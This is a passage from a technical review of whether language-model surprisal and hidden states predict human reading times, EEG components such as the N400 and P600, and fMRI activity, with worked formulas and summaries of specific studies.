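| Regressive go-past time, next word | 584 ms | 29 ms | 290 ms |

Forward reading time would be much too long, and go-past time would still be too short. A single surprisal value per word can't fit both measures unless their slopes differ far more in garden-path sentences than in ordinary ones, and the theory doesn't explain why they would.

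A defender of surprisal could reply that expectations vary from one reading to the next. On this account, readers who happen to have the right analysis in mind find "deserves" only mildly surprising and read on, while the others are very surprised and go back to reread. This is plausible, but it requires a theory of who misreads the sentence and how often, in addition to a model of word probabilities.

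*Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms* (2026) develops a statistical model with some of these parts. It separates the probability of being misled from how much being misled and reanalysis each slow reading, and it allows for readings in which people weren't paying attention. The model reproduces patterns of rereading and answers to comprehension questions across four reading tasks, including eye tracking, and predicts held-out data better than a simpler model that used GPT-2 surprisal. This comparison supports treating readings as a mixture of different cases, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of reanalysis, because the two models differ in several ways.

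### What could count against surprisal theory

If researchers are allowed to train a model on anything, including the reading times themselves, they can probably find word probabilities that fit almost any pattern of reading difficulty. Yoshida and colleagues recognise that their own result makes this problem worse, and they ask what evidence could still refute surprisal theory.

They did find one pattern their method failed to reproduce. People take longer over "attacked" in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator". Many researchers attribute this to memory, because the reader must recall the reporter from further back. After training on such pairs, even the best model captured only 22% of the slowdown, and the fit to ordinary text mostly got worse. So the method can't fit every pattern, although the researchers leave open whether more or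 different training data would overcome this limit.

One of their proposals is to accept probabilities only from certain sources, such as models trained on natural text in amounts that a person might encounter. This would make the theory testable, but the evidence so far is against it. Some of the grammars that Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested were trained on 100 million words of child-directed speech, subtitles, stories and encyclopedia articles, a collection meant to approximate a child's experience of language. These grammars underpredicted garden-path effects as badly as the other grammars did.

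Their other proposal is that surprisal theory should require readers to actually hold several analyses in mind, with the probabilities the theory assigns. Evidence from the brain could then count for or against the theory. Surprisal theory would also become a true rival of reanalysis, since a reader who already has the correct analysis in mind does not need to build it afterwards.

Cloze responses are a more direct check, because they measure people's expectations without using reading times. *Cloze, Frequency, Surprisal, or Plausibility?* (2026) compared several predictors of self-paced reading on 11 types of ambiguous and unambiguous sentences and found cloze probability to be the most robust. This somewhat supports the idea that people's expectations differ from language models' predictions in ways that matter for hard sentences, though a robust predictor may not account for the full slowdown.

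The cloze task can show which continuations people consider likely, though it can't measure a probability of one in a billion. Researchers could ask people to continue "The suspect sent the file" and compare their answers with GPT-2's predictions before and after the extra training. If the trained model fitted reading times better but matched people's answers less well, its extra bits of surprisal would be hard to interpret as the reader's expectations.

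## Surprisal as a predictor of the EEG response to words

A reading time combines everything that happens while the eyes are on a word, from recognising its letters to working out what the sentence means. EEG records the brain's response millisecond by millisecond, so researchers can test both whether and when surprisal predicts it. Most of this work concerns the N400, the negative deflection about 400 milliseconds after a word, because it was already linked to cloze probability.

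### One voltage for each word and reader

The analysis begins by cutting the continuous recording into short stretches, one per word, typically from 100 milliseconds before the word appears to about 900 after. Researchers discard stretches with blinks or other large disturbances. They then average the voltage between 300 and 500 milliseconds over a group of electrodes near the centre and back of the head, where the N400 is strongest. This leaves one number, in microvolts, for each word and participant, and a regression predicts it:

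N400(*w*ₜ) = baseline terms + *c* · surprisal(*w*ₜ) + adjustments for the participant and the word + error

The baseline terms are similar to those used for reading times. Because the N400 is a negative voltage, a negative *c* means that more surprising words evoke a larger N400.

When people read a sentence, the brain is still responding to one word when the next appears, so the EEG voltage at the start of each word varies. Many researchers correct for this by subtracting the average voltage over the 100 milliseconds before the word. Others include this average as a predictor in the regression, because subtracting it can create artificial differences later in the response.

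### Ordinary sentences

*The ERP response to the amount of information conveyed by words* (Frank, Otten and colleagues, 2015) reported one of the first comparisons of this kind. Twenty-four native English speakers read 205 sentences from little-known novels one word at a time, with a new word every 700 milliseconds on average. The researchers computed surprisal using n-gram models, recurrent neural networks and probabilistic grammars.

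The team examined six components of the EEG response and four measures of how informative a word is. With that many combinations, some were bound to look promising by chance, so the team searched for effects in half of the participants and tested them on the other half. Four effects looked promising in the first half, but only the link between word surprisal and the N400 was confirmed in the second.

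The effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in surprisal made the N400 larger by about 0.2 microvolts, and responses to the least and most surprising words differed by about 1 microvolt. If single responses have a standard deviation of 5 microvolts (an invented but plausible figure), surprisal explains (0.2 / 5)², or 0.16%, of their variance. The study could detect this effect because it had almost 32,000 responses. Experiments that vary only the last word of specially written sentences typically find differences of about 4 microvolts.

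Models that predicted English text better also produced surprisal values that fitted the N400 better. Frank and colleagues argue that this makes a confound unlikely, since it would also have to vary with model quality. The trend has also lasted longer than the similar one for reading times, which reversed once models became large.

The grammars explained nothing beyond what the simpler models explained, so the team concluded that readers do not use hierarchical sentence structure to form expectations. Brennan and Hale (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Hierarchical structure guides rapid linguistic predictions during naturalistic listening*, which used EEG recorded while people listened to an audiobook. Predictions of the next word's part of speech matched the brain response better when they took hierarchical structure into account. The two studies differ in task, grammar and measure,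 so the null result in reading is weak evidence against hierarchical expectations.

### Four endings for the same sentence

In ordinary text, a predictable word is usually also plausible and related to the topic. In *Strong Prediction*, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these properties. Fifty students read sentences built from 125 openings and four kinds of ending. The cloze and plausibility figures are averages for each kind of ending.

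| "It's hard to admit when one is…" | Kind of ending | Cloze probability | Implausibility, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wrong" | Best | 49.8% | 1.4 |
| "incorrect" | Related to the best | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| "lonely" | Unrelated to the best | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| "screened" | Implausible | 0% | 4.3 |

The N400 was smallest for the best endings, larger for unrelated endings, and largest for implausible ones. Related endings evoked almost the same response as the best endings, although people had hardly ever produced them in the cloze task.

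The researchers then compared several predictors of these responses. One was surprisal from the largest original version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. Another was semantic similarity, which they computed from two existing sets of word vectors, GloVe and fastText. These represent words that occur in similar contexts by similar vectors. If **c** is the average vector of the words in the opening and **w** is the vector of the final word, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

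similarity = (**c** · **w**) / (|**c**| |**w**|)

The table shows how much each predictor improved a regression that already included word frequency and the number of similarly spelled words. The values are χ² statistics, equal to twice the gain in log-likelihood.

| Predictor | Improvement in fit (χ²) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 surprisal | 126.6 |
| Human plausibility ratings | 114.5 |
| Similarity to the opening, fastText | 49.1 |
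| Cloze probability | 31.6 |
| Similarity to the opening, GloVe | 30.6 |

Neither plausibility (1.9) nor either measure of similarity (0.4) significantly improved a regression that already included surprisal. Adding surprisal to a regression that already included similarity improved it a great deal (between 78 and 96). Michaelov and colleagues conclude that several apparently separate N400 effects may all be effects of predictability.

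The comparison puts cloze at a disadvantage because three of the four kinds of ending have a cloze probability close to zero. *So Cloze yet so Far* (2021) raised a similar objection to an earlier comparison whose conditions were matched for cloze. In a larger analysis combining eight English datasets with 492 participants, surprisal from two recent open models still improved predictions of the N400 beyond cloze (Xiao, Duan and colleagues, 2026, *Contextualized Representations from LLMs Explain Unique Variance in Language Processing*). Giving the models the earlier sentences that participants had read, as well as the current one, improved the predictions a little more.

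The brain may respond to semantic similarity even though similarity had little to add to GPT-3's surprisal as a predictor. Surprisal correlated at −0.61 with fastText similarity, so it already contained much of the same information. Averaging word vectors also ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average.

GPT-3 also didn't fully reproduce the small N400 to related endings like "incorrect". Adding the final word's similarity to the best ending improved the fit slightly, but not significantly after correction for multiple tests.

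Surprisal is consistent with an older finding that unlikely sentence endings evoke an N400 of about the same size whether or not the context strongly suggested another word, because surprisal depends only on the probability of the word that appeared. For example, in "The bill was due at the end of the hour", the context strongly suggests "month" instead of "hour", whereas in "He kicked himself when he realized that he forgot the key", no single ending is obvious.

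The N400 does not seem to rise in proportion to surprisal. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude* tested 30 combinations of model and dataset, and in 27 of them surprisal raised to the power 0.6 explained everything that probability and surprisal explained together. On this curve, an increase from 10 bits to 11 changes the predicted N400 less than half as much as an increase from 1 bit to 2. Reading times do not level off in this way, which is another reason not to treat the N400 as a direct measure of the effort that slows readers down.

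### Sounds, grammar and meaning in speech

A word can be unexpected even when its part of speech is expected. Suppose that after "He spread the warm bread with" a model gives nouns a total probability of 0.9. The word "socks" then has a very high surprisal, but its part of speech has a surprisal of only 0.15 bits. The same word probabilities can also be used to predict sounds. Once a listener has heard the first sound of "butter", only words that begin with that sound are still possible, and their relative probabilities determine which sound is likely to come next.

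*A hierarchy of linguistic predictions during natural language comprehension* (Heilbron, Armeni and colleagues, 2022) used a neural network to separate expectations in this way and compared them with brain recordings from people listening to audiobooks. Unexpected meanings, parts of speech and speech sounds were each associated with a distinct pattern of brain activity. Expectations about words also influenced expectations about sounds, as would be expected if the brain passes predictions from higher levels to lower ones.

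These participants were listening to speech. The result for sounds may have no close counterpart in reading, because speech sounds arrive one after another, whereas a reader can see all the letters of a short word at once. The separation of grammar from meaning is more likely to carry over to reading. If it does, a single surprisal value combines expectations that the brain handles differently.

Kölbl, Tziridis and colleagues (2026), in *The predictive brain*, also used an audiobook. They recorded EEG from 29 people together with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They used three language models to estimate how predictable each noun was. More predictable nouns evoked a smaller N400, and EEG activity over left frontal and temporal regions was greater before these nouns.

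In Neuroscience News' *Human Brains and AI Share Predictive Language Processing Principles*, Krauss, one of the researchers, says the results prove that the brain actively predicts language. The relevant evidence is the brain activity before the noun. But the brain is still responding to the earlier words then, and those words differ between predictable and unpredictable nouns, so a difference in the response to them could look like anticipation of the noun. Schilling, another researcher on the team, adds that brains and language models may reach similar results without working in the same way.

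### Words that suit the topic but not the sentence

The N400 differs most clearly from surprisal when a word is closely related to its context but makes no sense there. "The hearty meal was devouring" reverses the usual roles by making the meal the eater, yet "devouring" evoked an N400 that was not significantly larger than in "The hungry boy was devouring". Similarly, replacing "eggs" with "boys" in "For breakfast the eggs would only eat" did not significantly change the N400 to "eat".

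In *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2020) calculated surprisal for the sentences about the meal and the boy. Surprisal was significantly higher in the reversed version, so it wrongly predicted a larger N400. They used recurrent networks, but surprisal from transformers fits the N400 better, so Michaelov and colleagues consider the question open. They also suggest that "hearty meal" may prepare the reader for "devour" with any ending, which would make "devouring" almost as easy to process as "devoured".

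Another possibility is that surprisal misses something readers use to work out who did what. *Surprisal From Language Models Can Predict ERPs in Processing Predicate-Argument Structures* added a preference for interpreting a noun as the one performing the action. In German, the regression with both surprisal and this preference was the best of those compared, although the preference's effect was only about a sixth as large as surprisal's.

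A related earlier word does not always cancel the effect of a word's poor fit with its sentence. When people read only the two words "tin" and "aluminum", the second word produces a much smaller N400 than it does in an unrelated pair. When a sentence about a grinding noise ends with someone putting "a tin can right down the garbage aluminum", the earlier "tin" still reduces the N400, but far less than a sensible ending does. The relative influence of word association and sentence meaning therefore varies, and a theory of the N400 has to explain when each one matters.

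Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025) tested larger models on three German experiments designed to separate association from expectancy, in *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*. One experiment used short stories that all continued with "Before long, he opened the menu". The table describes the responses to "menu" in general terms, including the P600, a positive deflection that usually begins around 600 milliseconds after a word.

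| Story opening | "Menu" associated with it? | "Menu" expected? | N400 | P600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "John entered the restaurant." | Yes | Yes | Smaller | Smaller |
| "John left the restaurant." | Yes | No | Smaller | Larger |
| "John entered the apartment." | No | No | Larger | Larger |

A perfect estimate of how expected "menu" is would match the last column but not the N400. However, Krieger and colleagues found that association with the context also lowers a model's surprisal, especially in smaller models. After "John left the restaurant", such a model gives "menu" a surprisal that is too low to match the P600 but too high to match the N400.

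This may explain why surprisal from better models fits the N400 well in ordinary text but not here. In ordinary text, expected words are usually associated words too, so the difference between expectation and association hardly matters. In the story about the menu, a model that represents the situation more accurately should fit the N400 worse.

### The P600

Words that force readers to abandon their analysis of a garden-path sentence evoke a P600, so many researchers interpreted it as a sign of grammatical repair. But "devouring" also evokes a P600, even though the sentence about the meal is grammatical. Krieger and colleagues instead propose that the P600 may be a better measure of surprisal than the N400, because it grows with implausibility and association does not affect it.

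Earlier results on ordinary sentences were mixed. Frank and colleagues found no link between surprisal and the P600, but De Varda and colleagues later found one in the same recordings using surprisal from GPT models. The P600 is hard to measure during continuous reading. In those recordings, the next word sometimes appeared after only 627 milliseconds, in the middle of the P600.

The N400 can also hide the P600 that follows it. If an unassociated word lowers the voltage by 3 microvolts and its implausibility raises it by 2, the electrodes record a drop of 1 microvolt and there is no visible P600. To correct for this in the menu experiment, the researchers fitted a regression at each moment and electrode:

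voltage = *b*₀ + *b*₁ · plausibility + *b*₂ · association + error

They then recalculated the voltages with association held at its average for every sentence. A P600 appeared for both kinds of unexpected "menu". This correction works only if the two effects add together, which is a reasonable assumption but hard to check when they overlap.

In another of the three experiments, the target word was familiar because it had appeared earlier in the text. The N400 then stayed the same however implausible the sentence was, while the P600 grew as the sentence became less plausible.

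Across the three experiments, surprisal significantly predicted the voltage in 17 of 18 combinations of model, experiment and time window. For two of the models, it did so even in the N400 window of the experiment that had no N400 effect. But when Krieger and colleagues used surprisal to reconstruct the voltage in each condition, the reconstructed differences between conditions were too small, and in several cases their pattern was wrong. A significant coefficient therefore shows only that surprisal and voltage tend to vary together. Many other results in this field consist of little more than such a coefficient or a comparison of fits.

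In these experiments, the conditions fall in a different order for the N400 than for the P600, so no single increasing function of surprisal can match both components. To address this, *Decomposition of surprisal* (2024) splits a word's surprisal into parts to model several EEG components. *Neurobehavioral Correlates of Surprisal in Language Comprehension* uses a neural network with two stages. The first stage retrieves word meanings, and changes in it represent the N400. The second combines those meanings into an interpretation, and changes in it represent the P600.

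### Prediction, retrieval or integration

*Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes two main explanations of the N400. In one, a large N400 reflects difficulty integrating the word with what came before. In the other, the N400 reflects the work of activating the word's meaning, and it is smaller when the context has already partly activated that meaning. This could happen because the context led the reader to predict the word, or just because it contains related words.

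| Explanation | Why "butter" evokes a small N400 after "He spread the warm bread with" |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The reader expected "butter", or something with its properties |
| Relatedness | "Spread" and "bread" had already activated related meanings |
| Integration | "Butter" is easy to combine with the rest of the sentence |

All three imply that predictable words should evoke a smaller N400, so a correlation with surprisal supports all of them. The correlation does not show that the reader's response also reflects prediction, even though surprisal is calculated from the model's predictions.

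Frank and colleagues argued for retrieval over integration. Their models captured little about meaning, so it was unclear why the models' surprisal should measure how well a word's meaning fits a sentence. That argument does not extend to newer models. In the experiment by Michaelov and colleagues, GPT-3's surprisal correlated at 0.85 with human ratings of implausibility. Michaelov and colleagues accept that words which are easy to integrate are also likely to be easier to predict, but they still favour prediction, partly because GPT-3 was trained to reduce surprisal. This training makes surprisal a natural measure of prediction error, but it is not evidence about what produces the N400.

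Lopopolo and Rabovsky (2024), in *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400*, measured how much each word changed a network's internal representation of the sentence's meaning. They compared this measure with surprisal from a next-word model of similar size and design, trained on the same text. According to the overview *Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Language*, each measure explained part of the N400 that the other did not. Word prediction alone therefore seems insufficient to explain the N400, though readers could also be predicting meanings.

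Sentences with reversed roles are harder to explain if the N400 reflects integration, the process of combining a word's meaning with its context. "The hearty meal was devouring" is difficult to make sense of, yet the N400 stays small and the difficulty shows up later, in the P600. This pattern best fits the idea that the N400 mainly reflects access to a word's meaning. It doesn't show whether prediction or related words make that access easier.

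Evidence of prediction has to come from before the word appears. *Hyper-speed meaning and form predictions* cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues with sentences that led readers to expect either a living thing or an object. Before the expected word appeared, EEG patterns were more similar across the living-thing sentences than across the object sentences. This suggests that readers had begun to activate some of the word's meaning, although the two sets of sentences also differed in the words already read. Evidence that readers predict a specific word is weaker. *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension* (Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, 2018) is one of the studies that failed to replicate the effect of "a" and "an" that DeLong and colleagues had reported.

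Comparing groups of readers could also help. Martin and colleagues reported in 2013 that people reading in a second language predict the next word differently from native speakers. A language model gives a sentence the same surprisals whoever reads it, so a difference between the two groups would have to come from the readers. But part of the 2013 evidence also came from short function words, where N400 effects have been difficult to reproduce.

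## Surprisal as a predictor of fMRI activity

EEG gives researchers a separate voltage for each word, but each fMRI image spans several words, and the blood response is so slow that the responses to neighboring words overlap. Researchers therefore calculate what the signal would look like if every word raised it in proportion to its surprisal, and compare that prediction with the recording.

### Adding up overlapping responses

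The name for this calculation is convolution. It assumes that every word triggers a blood response of the same shape, scaled by the word's surprisal, and that overlapping responses add together:

predicted signal(*t*) = *c* × Σᵢ surprisal(*w*ᵢ) × *h*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)

Here *t*ᵢ is the moment when word *i* begins, and *c* is the coefficient that the regression estimates. The response function *h* describes how the blood signal rises and falls after a brief burst of neural activity. A common version subtracts a small, late curve from a larger, early one, because the signal dips slightly below its starting level before it recovers:

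*h*(*t*) = *t*⁵e^(−*t*) / 5! − (1/6) × *t*¹⁵e^(−*t*) / 15!

The hemodynamic response function *h* peaks at five seconds. In this example, a slow speaker says "warm bread with socks" at two words per second. The surprisals are made up, and each weight is the value of *h* as a fraction of its peak.

| Word | Begins at | Surprisal | Weight in the image at 4 s | Weight in the image at 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
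| "warm" | 0 s | 8 bits | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| "bread" | 0.5 s | 3 bits | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| "with" | 1 s | 2 bits | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| "socks" | 1.5 s | 16 bits | 0.38 | 0.97 |

image at 4 s: 8 × 0.89 + 3 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.57 + 16 × 0.38 = 16.6

image at 6 s: 8 × 0.91 + 3 × 0.98 + 2 × 1.00 + 16 × 0.97 = 27.7

If the last word had been "butter", with a surprisal of 2 bits, the values would have been 11.3 and 14.2, so the surprising word clearly affects the signal. But the image at six seconds hardly shows which word was surprising. Swapping the surprisals of "warm" (8 bits) and "socks" (16 bits) would change that value by less than 2%. The value at four seconds would change more, from 16.6 to 20.7, so the word's position can only be recovered from how the signal develops over several images. In a real story, the words before and after these four also contribute. The response stays above half its peak for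 about five seconds, long enough for about fifteen words.

Because the responses add up, the predicted signal also rises when the speaker talks faster, even if no word is surprising. Careful analyses therefore include word rate, a predictor that counts every word as 1 and is convolved the same way. In *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026), word rate predicted activity strongly in the auditory cortex and moderately in the language network. After the effect of word rate was removed, surprisal still predicted activity in the language network, and did so better than in the auditory network.

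The standard response function fits some brain regions badly, so it is safer to estimate its shape from the data. The usual methods for this need evenly spaced events, and spoken words are not evenly spaced. Some researchers interpolate surprisal between words, although it has no value there. Shain, Blank and colleagues (2020), in *fMRI reveals language-specific predictive coding during naturalistic sentence comprehension*, instead used a continuous-time regression. It starts from the standard function and adjusts the shape for each region while estimating the coefficients. The resulting curves differed only slightly from the standard one.

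### Language regions and general-purpose regions

Shain and colleagues asked whether the brain predicts words with machinery specific to language or with the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that support working memory, attention and self-control in many kinds of task. One reason to suspect this network is that prediction effects tend to be weaker in children, older people and second-language speakers, possibly because they have fewer of these general resources to spare. The network might help when a word is hard to process, or it might track the wider context and update predictions that turn out wrong. In either case, its activity should rise with surprisal.

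Earlier fMRI studies of natural language disagreed about where in the brain surprisal predicts activity. Each had 22 to 40 participants, assumed the standard hemodynamic response function and did not test its regressions on held-out data. Shain and colleagues scanned 78 people, who listened to an average of 13.5 minutes of the Natural Stories texts. They located the language and multiple-demand networks in each person by comparing responses to sentences and nonwords, as Gao and colleagues did for the language network. Multiple-demand regions respond more to the nonwords, which take more effort to read.

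Shain and colleagues used surprisal from a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from only the previous four, and from a probabilistic grammar. Neither model is a transformer. The baseline included loudness, word rate, word frequency and the position of each image in the scan. They fitted the regressions to alternate 60-second stretches of the recordings and tested them on the rest. The table shows the resulting gains in log-likelihood that they reported.

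| Comparison | Language network | Multiple-demand network |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram surprisal added to the baseline | 182 | 3 |
| Grammar surprisal added to the baseline | 183 | −29 |
| 5-gram surprisal added to grammar surprisal | 61 | −8 |
| Grammar surprisal added to 5-gram surprisal | 61 | −40 |

All four gains in the language network were significant, but none of the changes in the multiple-demand network was a significant improvement. In every comparison, surprisal improved the predictions for at least 60% of participants, and the effect stayed significant without the five who showed it most strongly.

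The full regression explained 2.3% of the variance in held-out activity in the language network. To find out how much it could have explained, the researchers predicted each person's activity from the average of everyone else who had heard the same story. This prediction explained 6.2% of the variance, which served as the noise ceiling, so the regression reached 37% of the ceiling. The 37% covers all the predictors together, including word rate and loudness, so the share due to surprisal must be smaller.

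In the multiple-demand network, the ceiling was only 1.3% and the regression explained nothing. The low ceiling suggests that this network's activity tracks stories much less closely, but it would also make a small effect of surprisal hard to detect. When the researchers compared the networks directly, surprisal had a significantly larger effect in the language network. Surprisal therefore probably matters more there, but it may still have a small effect in the multiple-demand network.

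Most of the six language regions responded to surprisal, but not all to the same kind. A region at the front of the left temporal lobe responded to 5-gram surprisal and hardly at all to grammar surprisal, while one in the lower frontal lobe showed the opposite pattern. Shain and colleagues treat these differences as tentative because the available tests are too prone to false positives. In the angular gyrus, the regression explained no held-out variance.

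They also take the separate effect of grammar surprisal as evidence that listeners build hierarchical sentence structure, which agrees with Brennan and Hale's EEG results. But the grammar can use context from further back than the four preceding words available to a 5-gram model, so longer context might explain some of its added predictive power. A transformer's surprisal would have been a useful control in the same regression.

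With surprisal in the regression, rarer words were associated with slightly lower brain activity. In reading-time studies, by contrast, rarer words slow reading even after accounting for surprisal. Word frequency and surprisal correlated at 0.78 in these stories, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate, and the researchers had no clear explanation for the lower activity.

### Difficulty that surprisal misses

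The multiple-demand network might still help with kinds of difficulty that surprisal doesn't measure. Wehbe, Blank and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Incremental Language Comprehension Difficulty Predicts Activity in the Language Network* by replacing surprisal with reading times, which reflect difficulty whatever its cause. They averaged self-paced reading times from 181 people and eye movements from 40 others for each word of the stories, then used these averages to predict the brain activity of 42 people listening to the same texts. The readers and listeners were different people, so one person's tiredness or wandering attention could not affect both measurements.

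Reading times predicted listeners' activity in the language network and its right-hemisphere counterpart, but not in the multiple-demand network. The listeners' recordings largely overlap with those of Shain and colleagues, so this is not an independent replication. It does connect the listening results to reading, since words that slowed readers down also raised activity in listeners.

Surprisal may miss difficulty that comes from memory demands, as Crabbé's results on long gaps between subject and verb suggested. In *Robust effects of working memory demand during naturalistic language comprehension* (2022), Shain, Blank and colleagues estimated how much each word of a story requires listeners to hold in mind or retrieve. These demands predicted activity in the language network even after the researchers controlled for surprisal, and again the multiple-demand network showed no effect.

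Many earlier experiments found that difficult sentences activate the multiple-demand network. Wehbe and colleagues point out that those experiments often used specially constructed sentences and added a task, such as judging a sentence or matching it to a picture. The network is sensitive to task demands, so the task may have caused the extra activity. Brain activity recorded while people listen to a story with no other task is a better guide to ordinary comprehension, although these listeners hear fewer very difficult sentences.

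### Larger models on fMRI data

Surprisal from larger models fits reading times worse, but for some years it was unclear whether this also held for fMRI. In *Comparison of Structural Parsers and Neural Language Models as Surprisal Estimators*, Oh, Clark and Schuler (2022) compared four sizes of GPT-2 using the recordings of the 78 listeners. The second-smallest model fitted best and the smallest worst, with no clear trend across sizes.

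In *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, Lin and Schuler (2025) repeated the test with 17 models from the three families that Oh and Schuler had tested on reading times. They added a second set of recordings, which Pereira and colleagues had published in 2018.

| | Natural Stories fMRI | Pereira fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 78 | 8 in one experiment, 6 in another |
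| Task | Listening to stories | Reading short passages, one sentence at a time |
| Brain data | One image every two seconds | One value per sentence |
| Surprisal | Every word, convolved | Last word of the sentence only |
| Do larger models fit worse? | Yes, significantly | Yes, significantly |
| The same after averaging over participants | Yes, significantly | Yes, but not significantly |

The reading data are the weaker of the two. The last word's surprisal doesn't measure how surprising the earlier words were, and the trend was no longer significant when Lin and Schuler averaged over participants. They suggest that averaging left too little data to detect the trend.

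The response function that Lin and Schuler print for their main analysis of the listening data peaks less than a second after a word begins, which is several seconds too early. This may be a misprint, but if the regressions used the formula as printed, they matched the images with the wrong words. Their additional analysis avoids this problem by skipping convolution and pairing each image with the word spoken about four seconds earlier, and larger models still fitted significantly worse there.

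Lin and Schuler say that their result resolves the earlier, inconclusive one. Their wider range of models probably helped, because it makes a weak trend easier to see. Their 17 models differ in size by a factor of more than 500, while the four GPT-2 models in the earlier study differ by a factor of about 13. But the two studies also used different baselines, and the earlier one estimated the response function from the data, so the additional models may not fully explain the change. Neither baseline included word frequency, and leaving it out could favour any model whose surprisal follows frequency closely.

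The evidence now leans towards a real decline in how well surprisal predicts fMRI activity as models get larger, though the decline is less regular than in reading times. Time pressure on eye movements could not be its only cause, because listeners don't have to decide when to move their eyes. The N400 still shows the opposite pattern, with better models predicting it better.

### Where activity rises and what it represents

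Of the recordings described here, only Pereira's come from people reading during the main task. The others come from people listening to stories, and in these the effect of surprisal appears mainly in the frontal and temporal language regions. In *Neural tracking of surprisal and semantic distance in naturalistic movie viewing*, O'Leary, Smith and colleagues (2026) found the effect in similar places in 20 adults watching the film *500 Days of Summer*. After they accounted for basic sounds and images, adding surprisal improved predictions of fMRI activity in the upper temporal lobes on both sides, the left lower frontal lobe and the right cerebellum.

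Semantic distance, a measure of how unrelated words are in meaning, improved predictions in the same areas. In the temporal lobes, each measure explained some activity that the other did not. The same region can thus respond to unpredictable words, changes of topic and demands on memory, so a significant effect of surprisal doesn't show which of these is its main function.

The effect also doesn't show that a region makes predictions, because integration could explain it too, as with the N400. The blood signal is too slow to separate activity just before a word from activity just after it. Shain and colleagues accept that integration could explain their results, although their title refers to "predictive coding".

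Surprisal also doesn't measure what a word means. If "butter" and "jam" are equally likely after "He spread the warm bread with", a regression on surprisal predicts the same signal for both, but anyone who understands the sentence must distinguish them. Averaging all the voxels in a region, as Shain and colleagues did, can hide the distinction in the brain data, because the two words might activate different voxels but produce the same average. To study what a region represents, researchers need predictors that differ between such words, such as a language model's hidden states, and they need to examine the voxels separately.

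## Predicting brain activity from a model's hidden states

An encoding model can tell "butter" from "jam" because it uses each word's whole hidden state, with separate weights for every voxel or electrode.

### From hidden states to a brain score

The researcher first runs the experiment's text through the language model and saves the hidden states from one layer. If a word has several tokens, the researcher either averages their vectors or uses the last one. For fMRI, the researcher must also allow for the slow blood response. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, scanned five people listening to podcasts and predicted their brain activity with a regression on four copies of each vector, delayed by 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. The regression can then estimate the timing of the response for each voxel instead of assuming a standard curve.

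The predicted signal in one voxel is a weighted sum of these numbers:

*ŷ*(*t*) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*)

Here *x*ⱼ(*t*) is the *j*th number at image *t*, and *w*ⱼ is its weight. With the smallest GPT-2 and four delays, each voxel has 3,072 weights. Antonello and Huth had about 90,000 voxels per person and 9,189 images for fitting. Ordinary regression would use many of those weights to fit noise, so most researchers use ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

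Σₜ (*y*(*t*) − *ŷ*(*t*))² + λ Σⱼ *w*ⱼ²

Suppose two of the numbers in the vector are almost always equal. Weights of 100 and −99 then give nearly the same predictions as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, but the first pair greatly magnifies any small difference between the two numbers in new data. The penalty is 19,801 × λ for the first pair and 0.5 × λ for the second, so ridge regression selects the second. If λ is too large, all the weights shrink towards zero and the model predicts hardly any change. Researchers therefore try a range of values for λ and keep the one that gives the best predictions on a part of the fitting data that they set aside.

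Researchers then use the fitted weights to predict recordings left out of the fitting, ideally from a different story. The raw score is the correlation *r* between the predicted and recorded signals, usually averaged over voxels and participants.

Even a perfect model would score below 1, because the recordings contain noise. Researchers estimate the best achievable correlation, the noise ceiling, from how well one person's recordings match other people's, or from how well repeated recordings of the same person agree. Many studies report the ratio:

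brain score = *r* / noise ceiling

*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives a typical case. For English listeners, a Llama 2 model reached a correlation of 0.213 against a ceiling of 0.251, which gives a brain score of 0.85. That correlation corresponds to only 4.5% of the variance in the recordings, and to 72% (0.85²) of the explainable variance, as estimated from the ceiling. A score of 0.85 therefore does not mean that the model explains most of what happens in the language network.

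The percentage of the ceiling that a study reports depends on whether it divides correlations or variances. The fMRI regression of Shain and colleagues reached 37% of its ceiling in variance, which would be 61% as a ratio of correlations. A ceiling based on other people's recordings leaves out any response that is reliable in one person but differs from everyone else's.

### 43 models and three datasets

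In the best-known study of this kind, *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues tested 43 models, from simple word vectors to recurrent networks and transformers, on three existing datasets. One used electrocorticography (ECoG), in which electrodes lie directly on the surface of the brain. Researchers can record this way only from patients who need the electrodes for medical reasons, usually epilepsy.

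| Dataset | Task | Recording | Participants | Noise ceiling | Best GPT-2's share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | Reading passages, one sentence at a time | fMRI | 10 | 0.32 | Close to 100% |
| Fedorenko | Reading sentences, one word at a time | ECoG | 5 | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| Blank | Listening to stories | fMRI | 5 | 0.20 | 32% |

Schrimpf and colleagues fitted linear regressions without the ridge penalty to 80% of the material and tested them on the rest. They did this five times with different test sets and reported each model's best layer. To estimate the ceiling, they predicted one person's recordings from those of the others and extrapolated to an infinite number of other people.

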